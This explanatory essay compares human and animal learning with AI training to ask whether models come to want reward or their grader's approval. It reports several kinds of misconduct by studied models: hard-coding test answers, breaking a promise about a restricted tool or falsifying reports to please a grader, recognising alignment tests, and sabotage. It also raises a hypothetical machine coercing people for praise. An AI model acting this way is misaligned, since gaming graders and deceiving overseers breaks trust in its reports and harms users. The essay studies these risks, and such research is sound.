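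Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they seemed to prefer. The researchers had not trained the models to have these preferences. They asked seven models to choose repeatedly between outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies, and ranked the outcomes for each model from its choices. The rankings correctly predicted about 94 per cent of further choices.

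The models then wrote essays, translations, grant summaries and reports on technical failures. According to the instructions, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if a piece won a competition. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. A panel of other models compared pairs of pieces without knowing which outcomes had been offered.

| What the researchers compared | How often the first piece won |
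|---|---|
| A preferred outcome with a less preferred one | 51% |
| An instruction to make a strong effort with no such instruction | 77% |
| A harmful outcome with no stated outcome | 41% |

The models could do better work when told to try, but promising them an outcome they preferred made no reliable difference. Even when good writing would save 1,000 lives, they wrote no better than when nothing was at stake. They may not have believed the sponsor was real, but then it is odd that harmful outcomes made their work worse. Perhaps harmful outcomes triggered a trained reluctance to help, which could happen even if the models doubted the sponsor was real.

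Preferences seem to matter more when a model chooses what to do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested 20 models that had to carry out the tasks they chose. When the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing lists, the models tended to pick shorter tasks than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The researchers found that more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences, and that training goals did not explain many of these preferences.

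Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models, so their result may not hold for those. The two studies also measured different things. A model can avoid a tedious task just by choosing another one, but writing a better essay for a preferred cause requires more effort. An inclination that affects which task a model chooses may be too weak, or too closely tied to choosing, to make the model work harder.

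## What the human cases suggest about value drift in trained agents

Coffee drinkers come to like a taste that arrives with caffeine, and game-playing agents have pursued keys that were only a means to reward. AI researchers disagree about whether more capable machines will develop in the same way, and both sides cite people as evidence. Some expect training to leave these machines wanting things that accompanied reward. Others think that a machine trained for long enough will come to want the reward itself, or at least the approval of whatever gives it.

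### What reward does to a learner

The best-known argument for the first view is *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), by the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner. He starts with someone who goes for pizza with friends after work. The taste of the first bite releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts, decisions and movements that led to it, such as the thought that it would be fun to see friends, the knowledge that the pizza shop is nearby, and the movement that raises the slice to the mouth. Hardly any of these are about reward, so the person becomes keener on friends and pizza shops but not on reward itself.

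Turner then imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations the robot was running at the time, which mostly concerned rubbish. Suppose the robot later discovers what the button does. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but nothing in its training has made that attractive. If the robot cares about tidy rooms, it has a reason not to press the button, because it could end up doing that instead of picking up rubbish.

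An agent that wants pizza and one that wants reward will both eat pizza if eating it is rewarded. To tell them apart, Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. Experimenters spoil a rat's food to test whether the signal still attracts the rat without the reward, while Turner considers whether an agent would still pursue reward without the task.

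Turner argues that training favours wanting anything that reliably comes with reward as strongly as it favours wanting reward itself. If the goal of a maze is always the only red object in it, training cannot distinguish wanting reward from wanting to reach the goal or wanting to touch red things. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, but people want food, company and stamps. This answers the objection that training should produce agents that want reward because it favours agents that collect a lot of it. However, it leaves open which of the things that come with reward an agent will end up wanting, and reward itself is still a candidate.

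Turner and Quintin Pope describe human values similarly in their shard theory. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner then worked, describes a shard as something that influences decisions when particular situations activate it. When a friend smiles, reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet or to tell a joke, and these grow into a lasting desire for friendship. A 2023 interview with Pope on the podcast AXRP presents the theory as a comparison between training an AI system and what one person learns in a lifetime.

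Some of the human evidence is consistent with the idea that situations switch desires on and off. Caffeine users showed their learned liking for a flavour mainly when they had gone without caffeine, and smokers who craved a cigarette lost interest in winning cash.

But people often do seem to want the reward. Turner concedes that most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry. He expects intelligent agents to want reward to some extent, but less than they want other things. In the replies to Turner's follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, one reader suggests that many people would stimulate their own reward systems if they could do it reliably. On this view, people mostly avoid drugs because drugs are a bad way to get reward over a lifetime.

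### Too much reshaping, or too little

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes (2025) considers a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, which would learn roughly as he thinks the brain does. It would have one process for learning facts and another for changing desires, which would use something like the temporal-difference rule. A person who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda learns a fact but wants the same things as before. A person who enjoys a new activity gains a desire to do it again.

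The second process makes the machine's desires fit its reward function more and more closely. Byrnes thinks this is dangerous, because every reward function that people know how to write has loopholes. If the reward includes human praise, for example, the machine could get more reward by threatening people until they praised it. A reward function that treats a means as an end, like the one in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, has another kind of loophole.

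Designers could stop the second process before the desires fit too well, but the machine would then keep any mistaken desires it still had, just as the agents that collected surplus keys did. Byrnes calls the first danger over-sculpting and the second under-sculpting.

Suppose people slightly prefer flattery, so they rate an assistant's honest answers 0.8 and its flattering ones 0.9. The assistant has learned that honesty is worth 0.8 but has never tried flattery, which starts with a value of 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, four accidental attempts at flattery raise its value to 0.45, 0.68, 0.79 and then 0.84, at which point the assistant prefers flattery to honesty.

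If the designers stop the learning after the third attempt, the assistant stays honest, but only because of when they stopped. An assistant that had tried flattery earlier would have kept flattering, even if the designers later corrected the ratings. Byrnes considers the fact that the outcome depends on the order of events to be the lesser problem with under-sculpting.

Byrnes worries more about what happens to a fixed desire when the world changes. A person deciding whether a new technology is good for people can consult their own feelings about it. A machine with a fixed desire for "human flourishing" but no such feelings would have to apply the idea to new cases in some other way, and Byrnes expects it to make blatant mistakes. One reader of his post objects that models such as Claude already reason well about unfamiliar moral cases, using what they learned from text. Byrnes doubts that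 these cases are really unfamiliar, since the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. This disagreement will be hard to settle until models face situations that nobody has written about.

People also sometimes prevent their own desires from changing. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of someone who refuses an addictive drug for fear of coming to want it. The brain's reward system would score the drug highly, but the person's learned values outweigh that. Some people with an addiction go further and take medicines such as disulfiram, which makes drinking alcohol unpleasant, or naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids. This is good for the person, but Byrnes asks readers to imagine being a programmer whose agent avoids or edits the reward function they wrote.

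Byrnes suggests that compassion survives because the brain pauses some of its learning. On his account, people learn what hurts others when others are present, and mostly don't unlearn it when they are alone and could harm someone without consequences. Similarly, learned values in O'Reilly and colleagues' model of conditioned reinforcement stop changing when the animal neither gets nor expects food. Both are hypotheses about the brain, but they show how a learner could keep a desire for a long time without malfunctioning.

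Turner and Byrnes agree that an agent can keep its learned values if it foresees that a reward would change them and avoids that reward, but they disagree about how often this will happen. Turner points out that the proofs that a learner will end up maximising reward assume it tries everything. People who did that would eventually take cocaine, even if they had to travel across the world to get it, and no sensible agent explores this way.

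Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) gives more weight to continual learning, which corrects a mistaken desire soon after the agent acts on it. The two main exceptions he allows are irreversible actions and experiences that the agent deliberately avoids. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an AI forum, records a stronger objection from the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms.

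Turner and Byrnes disagree partly because they have different machines in mind. Turner later limited his 2022 argument to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly to make well-rewarded actions more likely, whereas Byrnes is mostly discussing a future design. The human evidence doesn't clearly favour either of them. People stopped liking caffeinated flavours after the caffeine stopped, as Byrnes's account would suggest, but a taste for chili can last for life, perhaps because other rewards maintain it.

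### Whether models want the grader's approval

Language models often cheat on programming tasks, for instance by writing a test's expected answer into the program. Turner argues in his follow-up that this isn't evidence that they want reward, because they find an unintended solution without altering the reward signal. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model could easily have altered its own reward function but did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

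A model might also want the approval of the grader that decides its reward, a goal that lies between doing the task and getting the reward signal. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call it reward-seeking when a model acts on its beliefs about what a grader rewards, even against what users or developers want. To measure this, they changed a model's beliefs about its grader and tested whether its behaviour changed too.

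The researchers taught the model about the grader by training it further on invented articles, papers and textbooks that treated the claim as established fact. Stating the claim in a prompt would not have been reliable, because models can be suspicious of such claims. For one copy of the model, the documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, and that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, wants ordinary loops. A second copy learned the reverse. Both copies then wrote programs.

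Setting the grader against another authority rules out some simpler explanations. If the documents had mentioned only the grader, the model might have written more comprehensions because it assumed the user liked them too, or just because it had read so much about them. The researchers measured

grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader wants them − share when the grader wants loops

The figures in this table are invented to show how the measure works.

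| What guides the model | Grader wants comprehensions, other authority wants loops | Grader wants loops, other authority wants comprehensions | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | 90% | 10% | +80 points |
| The other authority | 10% | 90% | −80 points |
| A habit of writing comprehensions | 90% | 90% | 0 |

Højmark and colleagues applied this to several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a long run of reinforcement learning before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. When the researchers set two other authorities against each other, the gap between those two stayed small. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders rather than to authorities in general.

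The same thing happened with honesty. The documents now implied that the grader rewarded finishing a task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, or the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish. What the model believed the grader rewarded had much more effect on whether it kept its promise in the late version than in the early one. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

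The researchers also checked the measure on models whose inclinations they already had some evidence about. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to exploit its rewards. Its grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Another model trained to cheat, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which matched Redwood's view that it had taken up cheating less thoroughly. Højmark and colleagues then trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model sided most with the authority it had learned to please.

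This is better evidence than a model's written reasoning, because the experimenters changed the belief and the behaviour changed too. But the graders were fictional, and a model gives up very little by writing one kind of loop instead of another. The honesty tests are more convincing on that point. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training a released model gets.

The measure does not show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or because low scores lead developers to modify it. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition covers both. Something like a devaluation test might help, in which researchers teach further copies of the model that scores no longer affect what happens to it. If the model wants approval only to avoid modification, the gap should shrink. If the gap stays the same, the model may want approval for its own sake, or it may just have a strong habit of following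 graders.

One example goes against Turner's claim more directly. A late version of a model was asked for a random odd number, and stray text mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. By Turner's 2022 definition, it chose reward over the task, though one example doesn't show that it does so reliably. The prediction in his follow-up also requires the system to interfere with the reward signal itself. That is a reasonable way to test his original claim, but a user who asked for an odd number gets a wrong answer either way.

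Money may be the closest human parallel. Skinner thought that money becomes attractive because it accompanies many different rewards, and Turner's 2022 essay mentions a similar possibility for machines. If an agent learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, success at mazes strengthens only what helps with mazes, but thinking about reward could help with both. If the agent trains on a thousand kinds of task, each could strengthen its attention to the grader. The grader's approval would then be another thing that accompanies reward, and perhaps the only one present in every task. If so, the o3 results support the general idea that agents come to want what accompanies reward, but they also make it harder to share Turner's optimism about tidy robots.

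### Where people and models differ

People keep learning all their lives, so a coffee drinker who switches to decaf finds out over many cups whether coffee is still worth drinking without the caffeine. A released model's weights normally stay fixed between updates, so ordinary use doesn't weaken or strengthen its preferences.

Many methods for training language models also store no value for each situation, so extinction need not work as it does under the temporal-difference rule. REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, makes an answer more likely if it scored above average and less likely if it scored below. Suppose a single adjustable number controls how often a model mentions goblins, and it currently mentions them in a share p of its answers. The average change in that number at each step is

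α × p × (1 − p) × (score with goblins − score without)

where α is the learning rate. If p is 0.2 and goblins earn an extra point, the change is 0.16α. When the designers remove the extra point, answers with and without goblins score the same, so the average change is 0.

The habit does not fade as the value of a light does when it no longer leads to food, because the method only compares answers with one another. A goblin habit under REINFORCE would fade only if goblins made answers score worse. If goblins lowered the score by 0.05 points, perhaps by taking up space, the average change would be −0.008α, a twentieth as large as the change that built the habit.

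Real training is more complicated than this calculation. Changing a network for one purpose affects its other habits, and developers often penalise a model for moving too far from an earlier version, which could weaken a new habit. Some policy-gradient methods, including the widely used PPO, also normally train a separate estimate of value. But the calculation still gives a reason to expect some trained habits to last longer in models than a comparison with rats would suggest.

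Language models also begin reinforcement learning with ideas about reward that they have learned from text, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. For this reason, Turner has withdrawn, for language models, his 2022 argument that an agent would form other values before it learned about reward, as children love their friends long before they hear about dopamine. He also suggests that models may have picked up the idea that clever AI systems always seek reward, and may act accordingly.

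Byrnes sees a larger difference in how people and models acquire behaviour. People may imitate a skateboarder they admire and avoid imitating one they despise. A language model in its first stage of training learns to produce what a person would have written, whether or not anything has made it want to be like that person. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes guesses that this imitation might raise a model's chance of writing a certain difficult proof from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 0.1 per cent, about 156 doublings, and that later training might raise it to 30 per cent, about 8 more.

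If these guesses are roughly right, the model got most of its abilities, and probably much of its ordinary decency, from human writing. The experiments on animals and people are then more useful for understanding how later rewards change an existing character than for understanding where that character came from. Byrnes expects the comparison to become more relevant if developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks could make models less trustworthy.

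### Preferences under further training

In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied metagaming, their term for reasoning about scoring or oversight that goes beyond what the task describes. During o3's reinforcement learning, the share of answers in which the model mentioned that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although its training included no such tests. Longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where the length of the model's reasoning hardly changed. Since o3 became more interested in graders during reinforcement learning, it matters whether later training removed that interest.

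They then compared a late version from this training with the o3 that OpenAI released after alignment training.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| A quiz where a high score would block the model's release | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
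| Pressure to falsify logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

Metagaming, the habit of working out what a grader rewards, can survive alignment training because it helps the model earn reward. A model that works out that its grader now rewards honesty will give honest answers, and the reward for those answers also reinforces the metagaming. When the model guesses wrong, a small change in its beliefs about the grader may be enough to correct the answer.

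The third test gives a more hopeful result, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet say whether the model stopped thinking about graders or only stopped writing those thoughts down. The figures also describe how a model reasons and do not directly show its goals, since a model can consider what a grader wants and then ignore it.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found that models that learned to exploit programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting sabotage. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made them behave well in chat, but they still misbehaved when working as agents. The safety training had changed the models' behavior in situations like those it covered. Shard theory would predict this, but so would a less ambitious theory of habits.

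### Lessons for training and testing

Designers can try to vary what accompanies reward, so that only the intended goal always comes with it. This worked for the agents that collected shields, once their training included boards without monsters. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' study, more varied safety training also reduced the misbehaviour. But varying the tasks doesn't separate reward from the grader, and if the comparison with money is right, it may make the grader more attractive. Designers could use several graders with different faults, though a model that could tell which one it faced would learn to score well with each.

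Testing a model with the old payoff removed is easier than testing an animal. A rat starts learning that the food has stopped at the first unrewarded press, whereas a model with fixed weights can take the same test thousands of times without changing. Researchers can also give two copies of a model opposite beliefs, which they cannot do with a person. The drawback is that models may recognise the test, and a model that behaves well for that reason will pass even if it would behave badly elsewhere. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that signs of test awareness increased over training in the quiz where a high score would block the model's release, but not in a version where a low score would block it.

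Developers also probably shouldn't assume that removing a reward removes the preference it created. The REINFORCE calculation, the impossible programming task and ChatGPT's continued mention of goblins all suggest that the preference can persist. But misaligned actions in the log test almost disappeared after alignment training, and people's liking for new flavours faded without caffeine. Training against an unwanted preference is probably better than waiting for it to fade. Højmark and colleagues warn, however, that such training may change only what a reward-seeking model believes the grader wants, so developers would need to measure the preference again afterwards.

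The effect of a reward may also depend on what the learner takes it to mean. Children who drew for a promised certificate later drew less than children who got the same certificate as a surprise. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that when the instructions during training said that exploiting the tests was acceptable, models still learned to do it but were much less likely to misbehave elsewhere. The comparison is loose, because a model need not have a view of itself as a child does, but in both cases the effect of the same reward depended on the setting.

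This gives some reason to teach models why they should behave in a certain way, as well as training them on the behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older versions of Anthropic's Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did training on documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not the results of separate audits.

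These experiments do not show that the models adopted the reasons. A model could learn to give good reasons, just as it could learn to give honest answers, because graders reward them. Højmark and colleagues' method could be used to check whether training on reasons works as its designers hope. If it does, a model's honesty should depend less on what it believes its grader rewards.
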